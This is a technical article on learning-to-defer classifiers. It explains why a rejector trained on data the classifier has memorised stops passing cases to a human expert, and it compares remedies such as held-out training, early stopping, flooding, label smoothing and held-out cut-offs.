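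Developers should record whether the classifier was right and whether the expert was right separately, instead of reducing the two results to one label, "defer" or "keep". *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) proves that such labels lose information the best rule needs. Suppose a case is labeled "defer" only when the classifier is wrong and the expert is right. In one group of patients, this happens in 10% of cases, and both are right in the rest. In another group, it also happens in 10% of cases, but in a further 30% the expert is wrong and the classifier is right. The system should defer the first group and keep the second, even though both have 10% "defer" labels.

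### What the split costs

Setting aside 5,000 of 50,000 training images probably does little harm to the classifier, but setting aside the same number would do much more harm in a smaller project. Mozannar and Sontag's tests with smaller training sets give a rough estimate of the loss. Under the Confidence method, which trains the classifier without regard to the expert, accuracy on the images the classifier kept was 92.45% with 50,000 training images, 80.33% with 8,000 and 66.3% with 3,000, while coverage stayed between 72% and 73%. A developer who set aside 5,000 of 8,000 images might therefore lose 14 percentage points of accuracy on the cases the classifier keeps, far more than most rejectors could recover.

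Training on separate data reduces the number of images the expert must label from 50,000 to 5,000, because only the rejector's examples need the expert's answers. This matters in a hospital, where a radiologist's time may be the project's largest expense.

A held-out set of 5,000 examples may be too small to train the rejector. Each CIFAR-10 class would have about 500 held-out images and 40 classifier errors, giving an estimated error rate of 8% with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. For a group with the same error rate that makes up 2% of the images, the standard error would be 2.7 points. That is too imprecise to determine reliably whether an expert with a 5% error rate is better than the classifier on that group.

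### Out-of-fold losses

Developers can train the rejector on held-out losses and still train the final classifier on the whole training set. They divide the set into, say, five parts, called folds, train a temporary classifier on four of them, and record its losses on the fifth. They repeat this until each fold has been left out once. Every case then has an out-of-fold loss, which comes from a model that did not train on that case, and the rejector trains on these losses.

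With 50,000 images and 92% accuracy, the rejector would train on about 4,000 classifier errors instead of 400. But developers have to train five extra classifiers, and the expert has to label all the images. The losses also come from temporary classifiers that each learned from only 40,000 images. These are probably a little worse than the final classifier, which biases the rejector towards deferring.

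The idea goes back to David Wolpert's 1992 work on stacked generalization, or stacking, in which a second-level model learns how to combine the predictions of several first-level models. If the second-level model learned from predictions on cases the first-level models had memorised, it would give the most weight to whichever had memorised best. Wolpert therefore trained it on predictions for cases the first-level models had not seen. A rejector is a simple second-level model that only chooses between two answers.

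Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, used out-of-fold errors because their held-out set contained too few errors to train a model of their classifier's mistakes. The classifier predicts from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon, and a human reviewer can take over any day's decision. Yu and colleagues refitted the classifier on successively longer runs of earlier years and scored the years that followed, which added 707 days to the 488 held out. The classifier was wrong on 8.2% of the combined 1,195 days, or about 98 days.

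The resulting model ranked the classifier's errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, but it led to worse decisions. Its loss was 0.567 per day, counting each review as 1, compared with 0.416 for a simple rule based on confidence. In this scenario a missed warm day counts as much as 100 reviews, so with a perfect reviewer the system should ask for a review whenever the risk of a miss exceeds 1%. About 98 errors is very little data for estimating risks that small.

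They also trained deferral outputs on the 707 out-of-fold days, using the softmax and one-vs-all losses and a simulated expert who was 90% accurate. These systems cost 1.048 and 1.310 per day, more than having a perfect reviewer check every day. Using losses from data the classifier was not trained on therefore does not guarantee a good rejector. We can't tell how much these losses helped, because the study has no rejector trained on the classifier's own training errors for comparison.

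### When held-out training made things worse

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of training data comes from work on confidence rather than deferral, and it mostly favours the training set. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) froze a classifier and trained a second network, ConfidNet, to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true label. A low prediction means the classifier is probably wrong. They compared training ConfidNet on the classifier's training set with training it on a held-out set with 10% of the examples.

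The table shows each version's average precision, in percent, at detecting the classifier's errors on test data. A score of 100 would mean that every error ranked above every correct answer. MNIST and SVHN contain images of digits, and CamVid contains road scenes in which the network labels each pixel.

| Data and classifier | ConfidNet trained on the training set | ConfidNet trained on held-out data |
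|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 57.34 | 33.41 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 43.94 | 34.22 |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 50.72 | 47.96 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 49.94 | 48.93 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 73.68 | 73.85 |
| CamVid, SegNet | 50.28 | 50.15 |

The held-out version did worse in five of the six settings. In the first three, it also did worse than using the classifier's highest label probability without a second network. That simpler method scored 37.70%, 35.05% and 48.18%.

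Corbière and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of errors. Both MNIST classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both the training and held-out sets. At exactly 97%, the 6,000 held-out images would contain 180 errors, while the 54,000 training images would contain 1,620. A larger held-out set would contain more errors but leave less data for training the classifier. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 95.56% on the training set but only 65.96% on the held-out set, so the two sets had similar numbers of errors, roughly 2,000 and 1,700. CIFAR-100 was the only setting where held-out data gave a better result, though only by 0.17 points.

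Because a very accurate classifier makes few errors, its rejector may need far more held-out cases than a project can spare. This is a good reason to consider out-of-fold losses.

However, the advantage of the training set depends on the classifier still making errors there. The CIFAR-100 classifier misclassified more than 4% of its training images. If it had given every true label a probability of 0.999, as in the collapse, ConfidNet would have had the same target for every image and could have learned nothing about where the classifier was weak. None of the six settings included a classifier that fit its data this closely.

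Average precision also depends only on the order of the cases. Suppose a confidence model gives 0.99 to cases the classifier gets right 85% of the time, and 0.999 to easier ones. The order is perfect, but a rejector that compares these values with an expert's accuracy of 94% will never defer. A model trained on the classifier's training set could therefore score well in the table and still stop a system from deferring. The experiments involve no expert, so they cannot measure how often this would happen.

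### Classifier and expert data from different sources

In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag took the classifier's data and the expert's data from different sets, but they did this to save expert labels. CIFAR-10H provides about fifty human annotations for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, but none for the 50,000 training images. They used half of the annotated images for training and half for testing, and repeated this with ten random splits. The simulated expert labeled each image by drawing at random from that image's human annotations, and was right 95.22% of the time. The 5,000 annotated training images therefore contained only about 240 expert errors.

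They compared three methods. "Impute" trained a model on the 5,000 annotated images to predict when the expert errs, used it to fill in the missing expert results for the other 50,000, and then trained a network on all the images with the softmax loss. "Two-step" trained a network on the 50,000 images, then fine-tuned it on the 5,000 to learn when to defer. "Confidence" trained a classifier on the 50,000 images and a separate model of the expert on the 5,000. All figures are percentages.

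| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier on kept images | Expert on deferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impute | 96.29 | 51.67 | 99.20 | 93.18 |
| Two-step | 96.03 | 60.81 | 98.11 | 92.77 |
| Confidence | 95.09 | 79.48 | 96.09 | 90.94 |

All three kept deferring, and two were more accurate than the expert alone. Two-step is closest to the proposed remedy because the network learned when to defer using images it had not seen in the first stage.

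Still, this experiment does not isolate the effect of separate data. Models trained with the softmax loss kept deferring on CIFAR-10 even when the classifier and the rejector shared all their data, so there was no failure for separate data to fix. The experiment did not test the mixture loss, or train the classifier and the rejector on the same images with real expert answers. The two-step network's classifier could also change during fine-tuning, and the network may have memorised the 5,000 new images too. The most accurate method, Impute, attached expert results to the classifier's own training images.

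The same paper recommends a similar split for choosing the weight α in the softmax loss, with a network trained on about 80% of the training set and then fine-tuned on the remaining 20% for each candidate α. Mozannar and Sontag report that this often works as well as retraining from scratch, which suggests that a fifth of the data can be enough to learn deferral. However, the network is again not frozen, and they don't report whether it fitted either part of the data.

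### Post-hoc rejectors

Post-hoc methods freeze the classifier before training the rejector, but the rejector can still learn not to defer if it trains on cases that the classifier has memorised.

Narasimhan and colleagues developed two post-hoc methods to avoid the underfitting that deferral costs can cause. Their outlines of both have a single training sample and no separate data for the rejector. In the method that retrains the rejector, let r be its score, with positive values meaning "defer". The loss on a case is

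a · φ(r) + b · φ(−r)

where a is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right, b is 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 otherwise, plus any charge for asking, and φ is a function such as log(1 + e^(−z)) that falls as its input z rises. Classifier errors push the score up, while expert errors and the charge push it down.

If the classifier has fitted the sample, a is zero on every case and nothing raises the score. Any positive charge lowers it, even on cases the expert gets right, so never deferring gives the lowest possible loss. This loss is even more prone to the collapse than the mixture loss, which leaves a perfect expert an advantage of 0.001.

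The same loss works as intended on held-out cases. Suppose that, for some group of cases, the classifier is wrong 8% of the time, the expert is never wrong, and the charge for deferring is 0.02. With unlimited data, the rejector's estimate converges to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8. This is above one half, so the rejector defers.

Narasimhan and colleagues saw no collapse in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, both methods did better than joint training with the softmax or one-vs-all loss at most deferral rates. Their classifiers were small, with eight layers on the two CIFAR datasets, so they probably still made many errors on their training data. The results are therefore little evidence of how a rejector behaves when it reuses data that a large network has memorised.

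Their other method does not train the rejector. It uses the classifier's label probabilities and an estimate of the expert's error rate to defer when the expert's expected loss is lower. The error rate is estimated from the expert's own record, so it stays valid even when the classifier fits its training data perfectly. But if the classifier is overconfident, the method can still defer too few cases.

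The first of these methods to use held-out data explicitly comes from work on cascades, in which a small, cheap model can pass a case to a larger one. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, trained the rejector on a validation set with both models frozen. In one version, the target for each case is

1{second model is right} − 1{first model is right}

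The target is 1 when only the second model is right, −1 when only the first is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. The rejector learns to predict the average target and defers when its prediction exceeds the deferral cost. On data that the first model has fitted, the target can never be above zero, so a perfect rejector would never defer at a positive cost. On validation data, the target averages 0.08 for a group where the first model is wrong 8% of the time and the second is never wrong.

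Rejectors of this kind did better than deferring based on the first model's confidence when the second model was a specialist in dogs, when some training labels were random, and when the classes were much more unequal in training than in testing. There was little or no gain when both models were trained on the full data for all the classes. These results show that a rejector can learn useful deferral from held-out cases, but they don't include a comparison with the same rejector trained on the first model's training data.

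Training the rejector on held-out data stops the classifier's memorisation from misleading it, but the rejector can still overfit the held-out data. In one dog experiment, Jitkrittum and colleagues found that a rejector did far better on its own training cases than on test cases, even though it had only two hidden layers, with 64 and 16 units. A bigger held-out set reduces the problem slowly. In their theoretical guarantee, if the best available rejector is perfect, the upper bound on the extra error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of held-out cases, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many cases.

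Two works from 2025 use the term "two-stage" for the same arrangement. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) defines it as learning a deferral function for a predictor that is already trained and fixed. This definition allows a developer to train both stages on the same examples. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) extends the approach to regression, where the system predicts a number instead of a label, and proves that its losses are consistent for any fixed predictor. As with other consistent losses, the proof does not protect a developer who trains the rejector on examples the predictor has memorised.

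*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses one set of data for the classifier and the expert, a second for the rejector and a third for testing in its experiments on CIFAR-100 and a collection of medical images. The method gives each case two weights, one that is high when the classifier does well and one that is high when the expert does. The rejector learns the ratio between them and defers when the expert's weight is large relative to the classifier's. If the classifier had fitted the rejector's data, the classifier's weight would be at its maximum on every case, and the ratio would depend only on the expert. A developer could still force the system to defer a fixed share of cases, but the system would choose them based only on the expert's performance.

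Over 11 runs, the new method came first or second in the settings with noisy labels, unequal classes or a specialist expert, and all the methods were about equal on clean data. The target used by Jitkrittum and colleagues failed badly with a specialist expert on one medical dataset, perhaps because of overfitting, even though its rejector was also trained on separate data. In the noisy-label settings, the rejector's data had clean labels, so some of the benefit there may come from better labels rather than from fresh cases.

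### A classifier that cannot adapt to the expert

The main objection to freezing the classifier first is that it cannot then specialise in the cases the expert handles badly. Mozannar and Sontag's trials with two groups of cases and linear boundaries show how much this can matter. Their best jointly trained version beat separate training by 6.39 points (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06) and did about as well as a method that knew which group each case belonged to.

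This drawback depends on the classifier being too simple to fit both groups. The best possible classifier is the same with or without an expert, so specialising has no benefit for a flexible network with enough data. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) relies on this fact to train the classifier alone with an ordinary loss, and shows that the classifier and the rejector still approach the best pair as the data grow. Networks in which deferral collapses are flexible enough to fit every training label, so separate training should harm them less than it harms a classifier with a straight boundary.

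The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. At k = 5, with all 50,000 training images, joint training with the softmax loss beat the Confidence method by only 0.88 points. With 2,000 images, it beat Confidence by 7.79 points (70.12% against 62.33%). Specialisation may not explain the whole difference, since Confidence also has to train two networks on the same few images. Still, the difference makes separate training least attractive when data are scarce, which is also when it is hardest for developers to set aside a held-out set.

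In the experiment where deferral collapsed, freezing the classifier would not have reduced its specialisation, because the blocked gradient already kept it from adapting to the expert.

Where specialisation matters, developers can train the classifier and rejector together first, then freeze the classifier and train a new rejector on held-out cases. Narasimhan and colleagues trained the two jointly with no penalty for deferring, then froze the classifier and retrained only the deferral output. In 250 trials on artificial data, with a classifier limited to one straight boundary, this did as well as joint training or better at most deferral rates. A classifier can therefore keep what it learned about the expert when the rejector is retrained. Nobody seems to have tried this with a classifier that fully fits its training data and a new rejector trained on held-out data.

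## Early stopping, data augmentation and held-out thresholds

Developers with little data may have to train the classifier and the rejector on the same examples. They can then stop training before the classifier fits those examples too closely, or use data augmentation to make the examples harder to fit. They can also let the rejector stop deferring and then lower the score at which the system defers. Most of these methods still need some held-out data, but only to choose a setting, which usually takes fewer examples than training a rejector.

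### Saving the best joint checkpoint

Early stopping interrupts the collapse by ending training before the classifier's training loss gets close to zero. Developers usually decide when to stop by checking the classifier's accuracy on validation data, which are held-out examples for choosing settings. In the CIFAR-10 experiment at k = 8, the classifier kept improving after epoch 100 while the system got worse. Choosing by classifier accuracy would therefore have favoured the last epoch, when the rejector no longer deferred anything.

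Early stopping should monitor system accuracy, minus any penalty for asking the expert. Monitoring the classifier alone worked for the abstaining classifier that Thulasidasan and colleagues studied, because memorising random labels made its validation results worse. When the labels are correct, however, fitting them can improve the classifier while also ending deferral.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's weights. To keep the best joint checkpoint, as Mozannar and colleagues did for every method in their 2023 benchmark, developers can proceed as follows:

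1. Set aside validation cases and collect both the true labels and the expert's answers for them.
2. After each epoch, run the classifier and the rejector on these cases and calculate system accuracy.
3. If it is the highest so far, save the classifier and the rejector together.
4. When training ends, restore the saved pair and measure its accuracy on a separate test set.

The expert has to answer each validation case only once, because the same answers can be reused at every epoch. At a system accuracy of 94.5%, the standard error is about 0.3 points with 5,000 validation cases and 1 point with 500. A four-point fall would probably be noticeable with either set, but a half-point gain could easily go undetected with the smaller one.

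The best epoch to stop at in one run may be wrong for another. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) point out in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* that early stopping is sensitive to randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. Developers who find that epoch 100 is best and then retrain on all their data for 100 epochs could therefore miss the period when the rule defers usefully.

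At k = 8, the best checkpoint closes about four points of the seven-point gap between the finished system and the one trained with the softmax loss. At k = 9, it closes almost five points of a gap of a little over seven. If Mozannar and Sontag also reported the best epoch for k = 1 to 7, where accuracy never changed, then no epoch produced a useful rejector. Selecting the checkpoint by system accuracy also failed to help the mixture loss in the 2023 benchmark's CIFAR-10 test at k = 5, where the system did no better than the expert alone.

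Stopping early leaves the classifier less trained. At k = 8, the classifier from epoch 100 would make roughly 440 more errors per 10,000 images than the finished one when the expert is unavailable and it has to classify every image itself.

Developers could avoid this drawback by keeping two copies of the network, one from epoch 100 to decide which images to defer and one from epoch 200 to label the rest. If the later classifier were also four points better on the images that weren't deferred, system accuracy at k = 8 would be about 96.3%, up from 94.48%. Nobody appears to have tried this on a collapsed system.

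### Making the training set harder to fit

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, ran into a closely related problem. They gave a classifier an additional output, c, for its confidence in its own answer. If p is the probability of the true label, the loss on a training image is

−ln(cp + 1 − c) − λ ln c

A low c works like a hint, because it moves the probability in the first term towards 1. The second term penalises a low c, with weight λ. For a fixed p, the loss is lowest at c = λ/((1 + λ)(1 − p)), capped at 1. With λ = 0.1, an image with p = 0.5 should get a confidence of 0.18, and any image with p above 0.91 should get full confidence.

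Once the classifier has fitted its training set, full confidence (c = 1) on every image gives the lowest loss. DeVries and Taylor observed that c often drifted to 1 for every example. To counter this, they adjusted the penalty's weight, λ, after each training step to keep the average penalty, −ln c, near a chosen budget.

The budget kept c from reaching 1 everywhere, but it could not make up for the lack of training errors. Once the network classified every training image correctly, it began to give low confidence to images it should have found easy, and the estimates quickly got worse. The formula suggests that this happens because λ has to become so small to use up the budget that tiny differences in p matter. At λ = 0.0005, an image with p = 0.999 gets a confidence of 0.5 and an image with p = 0.9995 gets 1, although the classifier is practically certain about both.

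DeVries and Taylor prevented this with aggressive data augmentation. They randomly cropped and flipped the training images and used Cutout, which hides a random region of each image. The network rarely saw exactly the same image twice, so it kept making mistakes during training. They suggest that early stopping might also help. But they don't report how much augmentation improved the confidence estimates, and their system had no expert to defer to.

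Ordinary augmentation may only delay the problem. Thulasidasan and colleagues used random crops and flips, and their classifier still stopped abstaining. The CIFAR-10 run in which deferral collapsed used no augmentation, and there seems to be no published repeat that adds it. Some fall in deferral would be justified in such a repeat, because augmentation also makes the classifier more accurate on new images.

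### How high the training loss should stay

A training loss slightly above zero may not be enough to make the rejector defer when it should. Each expert mistake on CIFAR-10 has a loss of 2.303, so an expert who is wrong on a fraction e of a group of images has an average loss of 2.303e. If the classifier's training loss is b on every image in the group, the mixture loss favours deferring when e is below b/2.303. The best rule defers when e is below the classifier's error rate on new images. If that error rate is 10%, b would have to be about 0.23 for the two rules to agree. At b = 0.1, the rejector would defer on the group only if the expert's error rate were below 4.3%.

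Ishida and colleagues proposed flooding, a direct way to hold the training loss at a chosen level b. The network minimises |J − b| + b, where J is the ordinary training loss. Training proceeds as usual until J falls below b, when the gradient changes sign and pushes the loss back up. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation and a falling learning rate, flooding raised a classifier's accuracy from 88.05% to 89.61%. In many of their experiments, the best value of b still allowed the network to label every training image correctly.

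They did not test flooding on deferral. Developers would have to apply it to the classifier's loss alone, because if they flooded the whole mixture loss, the reversed gradient would push the rejector towards whichever party had the higher loss. Flooding also controls only the average loss. If every training image had a loss of 0.23, the rejector would defer wherever the expert's error rate was below 10%, even on kinds of images that the classifier always gets right.

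### Weight decay and label smoothing

Weight decay shrinks a network's weights, which limits the scores it can produce. To give one of ten labels a probability of 0.999, a network must score that label about 9 higher than each of the others, so strong enough decay keeps the training loss above zero. A weight decay of 0.0005 was too weak to do this in the CIFAR-10 collapse, where the network still fitted its training set perfectly. The abstaining classifier had the same setting, and its abstention rate still fell to zero.

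Ishida and colleagues likewise argue that, in large networks generally, mild regularisation (any technique that discourages overfitting) does not stop the loss approaching zero, and that it is hard to find a strength that holds the loss at a particular level. Stronger weight decay might even reduce deferral, because its penalty on large weights may favour never deferring.

Developers can also apply label smoothing on purpose, by taking a share α of the target from the true label and spreading it evenly over all K labels. With K = 10 and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true label and 0.01 for each of the others. A network that matches this target exactly has an ordinary cross-entropy of 0.094, so the classifier's loss no longer goes to zero.

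The rejector's behavior would depend on which loss the developer puts into the mixture. With a loss of 0.094, the rejector would defer to an expert whose error rate is below 4.1%. The smoothed loss itself has a minimum of 0.50, so with that loss the rejector would defer to any expert with an error rate below about 22%, and could go from deferring too little to deferring far too much.

There is also evidence that label smoothing makes a classifier's confidence less useful for choosing which cases to answer. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained networks on ImageNet and on street scenes, changing only the amount of smoothing, and let them reject images on which they had low confidence. Smoothing sometimes improved accuracy when the networks answered everything, but it made them worse at rejecting their mistakes.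 To keep errors on ImageNet to 1% of accepted images, the smoothed networks had to reject almost every image.

Xia and colleagues traced this to the gradient. Smoothing suppresses the highest score more when the classifier is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, so the scores separate right answers from wrong ones less well. Rescaling the scores after training largely reversed this effect. Their study had no expert, but a system that compares the classifier's confidence with the expert's would have the same problem. Smoothing could therefore raise the deferral rate while making the system worse at choosing which cases to defer.

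### Choosing a cut-off on held-out data

A threshold chosen on held-out data changes how the system turns the rejector's score into a decision, without changing training. If no validation case scores above 0.04, lowering the threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.03 may be enough to start deferral again.

To choose the cut-off by system accuracy, developers sort the validation cases by score, start with none deferred, and defer them one at a time from the highest score down. Each step adds one correct answer if only the expert is right, removes one if only the classifier is right, and otherwise leaves the total unchanged. The best cut-off is the point with the most correct answers. Mozannar and colleagues chose the cut-off by validation system accuracy after adding an ordinary classification term to their loss.

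Developers can instead choose a target coverage. To keep 90% of cases with the classifier, they put the cut-off at the 90th percentile of the validation scores. This requires neither true labels nor expert answers, but it forces the system to defer 10% of cases whether or not the expert does better on them. In their chest X-ray experiments, Mozannar and Sontag took the percentiles from the test set. That gives exactly the desired coverage and makes methods easy to compare, but a hospital has to fix the cut-off before it sees future patients.

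When most scores are nearly equal, a small change in the cut-off can change the deferral rate a lot. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested several ways to defer photographs of the retina in glaucoma screening. For methods based on the model's uncertainty, they lowered the cut-off in 200 steps, and a single step sometimes made the system defer everything. One type of network had such small uncertainty values that finer steps would have been in the fourth or fifth decimal place. A collapsed rejector may have the same problem, since its scores could all be close to zero. Setting the cut-off at a percentile of the validation scores makes it easier to find one, but a slight shift in the scores of new cases could still change the deferral rate a lot.

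Mozannar and Sontag recommend choosing α, the weight on the label term in the softmax loss, with an 80-20 procedure that also sets a cut-off. They first train a network on the larger part of the training set, using either the softmax loss at α = 1, aiming for the best system accuracy on a separate validation set, or ordinary cross-entropy, aiming for the best classifier accuracy. For each candidate α between 0 and 10, they then fine-tune that network on the smaller part and choose the cut-off that gives the highest system accuracy on the validation set. The final system uses the best combination of α and cut-off.

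This procedure could counter the collapse because it fine-tunes the network on new examples and sets the cut-off from held-out results. However, the network can also memorise the smaller part if fine-tuning goes on long enough. The same validation set is used to choose the stopping points, α and the cut-off, so the best accuracy measured on it will somewhat overstate accuracy on new data. No one has published a test of the procedure with the mixture loss.

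### What a cut-off cannot repair

Moving the cut-off changes how many cases the system defers but not the order in which it would defer them. The table shows six held-out cases with made-up scores from two rejectors.

| Case | Classifier | Expert | Score from rejector A | Score from rejector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| 2 | Wrong | Right | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| 3 | Right | Right | 0.020 | 0.020 |
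| 4 | Right | Right | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 5 | Right | Wrong | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 6 | Right | Wrong | 0.005 | 0.030 |

At the usual cut-off of 0.5, neither rejector defers anything, and the system gets four of the six cases right. At a cut-off of 0.025, each rejector defers a third of the cases. With rejector A, the system defers cases 1 and 2 and gets all six right. With rejector B, it defers cases 5 and 6 and gets two right.

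A developer who chose cut-offs to reach a coverage of two thirds would see the same deferral rate from both rejectors. Choosing them by system accuracy would reveal the difference, because no cut-off for rejector B gives more than four correct answers.

In the glaucoma study, one learned system similarly deferred mostly images of eyes with glaucoma, regardless of how well it classified them. As its deferral rate rose, its accuracy on the remaining images fell. Wundram and Baumgartner concluded that it had learned a shortcut.

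In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) set the cut-offs for three deferral methods on held-out data to reach a target coverage. On chest X-rays with a target of 90%, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of cases from the rarer class, which made up 3.21% of the training data. That may be sensible if those cases are harder for the classifier, but it changes the mix of cases the expert sees.

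In a second experiment, 226 people classified galaxy images that one of the methods had deferred. Those who saw a mix heavily dominated by one class were less accurate on that class. An expert's accuracy can depend on which cases the system defers, so a cut-off that looks best on stored expert answers may do worse in use.

A cut-off could restore useful deferral in the collapsed CIFAR-10 rejector if its scores still separate the expert's classes from the others. They might, because the expert's mistakes lower the scores much more directly for classes the expert does not know. At k = 8, a rejector that only recognised the expert's classes reached a system accuracy of 96.52%, about six points above a system that never defers. Sorting the collapsed rejector's scores on held-out images would be an easy way to find out how much of that gain is still available, but Mozannar and Sontag did not report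 those scores.

### The remedies compared

In the table, "expert answers" means the expert's answers to held-out cases, in addition to those that joint training already requires.

| Remedy | What it changes | Additional data | Tested against this collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best joint checkpoint | Restores an earlier classifier and rejector | Validation labels and expert answers | Partly: the best epoch helped at k = 8 and k = 9 |
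| Data augmentation | Makes training images harder to memorise | None | No; crops and flips did not save an abstaining classifier |
| Flooding | Holds the average training loss at a chosen level | Validation data to choose the level | No |
| Weight decay | Limits the size of the weights | Validation data to choose the strength | A setting of 0.0005 did not prevent it; no test of stronger decay |
| Label smoothing | Keeps the classifier from aiming for certainty | Validation data to choose the amount | No; it worsened the ranking of errors in systems without an expert |
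| Cut-off chosen by system accuracy | Changes which scores lead to deferral | Validation labels and expert answers | No |
| Cut-off chosen by target coverage | Fixes the approximate deferral rate | Validation inputs only | No |
| 80-20 fine-tuning with a cut-off | Updates the network on new examples, then changes the cut-off | Part of the training set, plus validation labels and expert answers | No; its authors designed it for the softmax loss |
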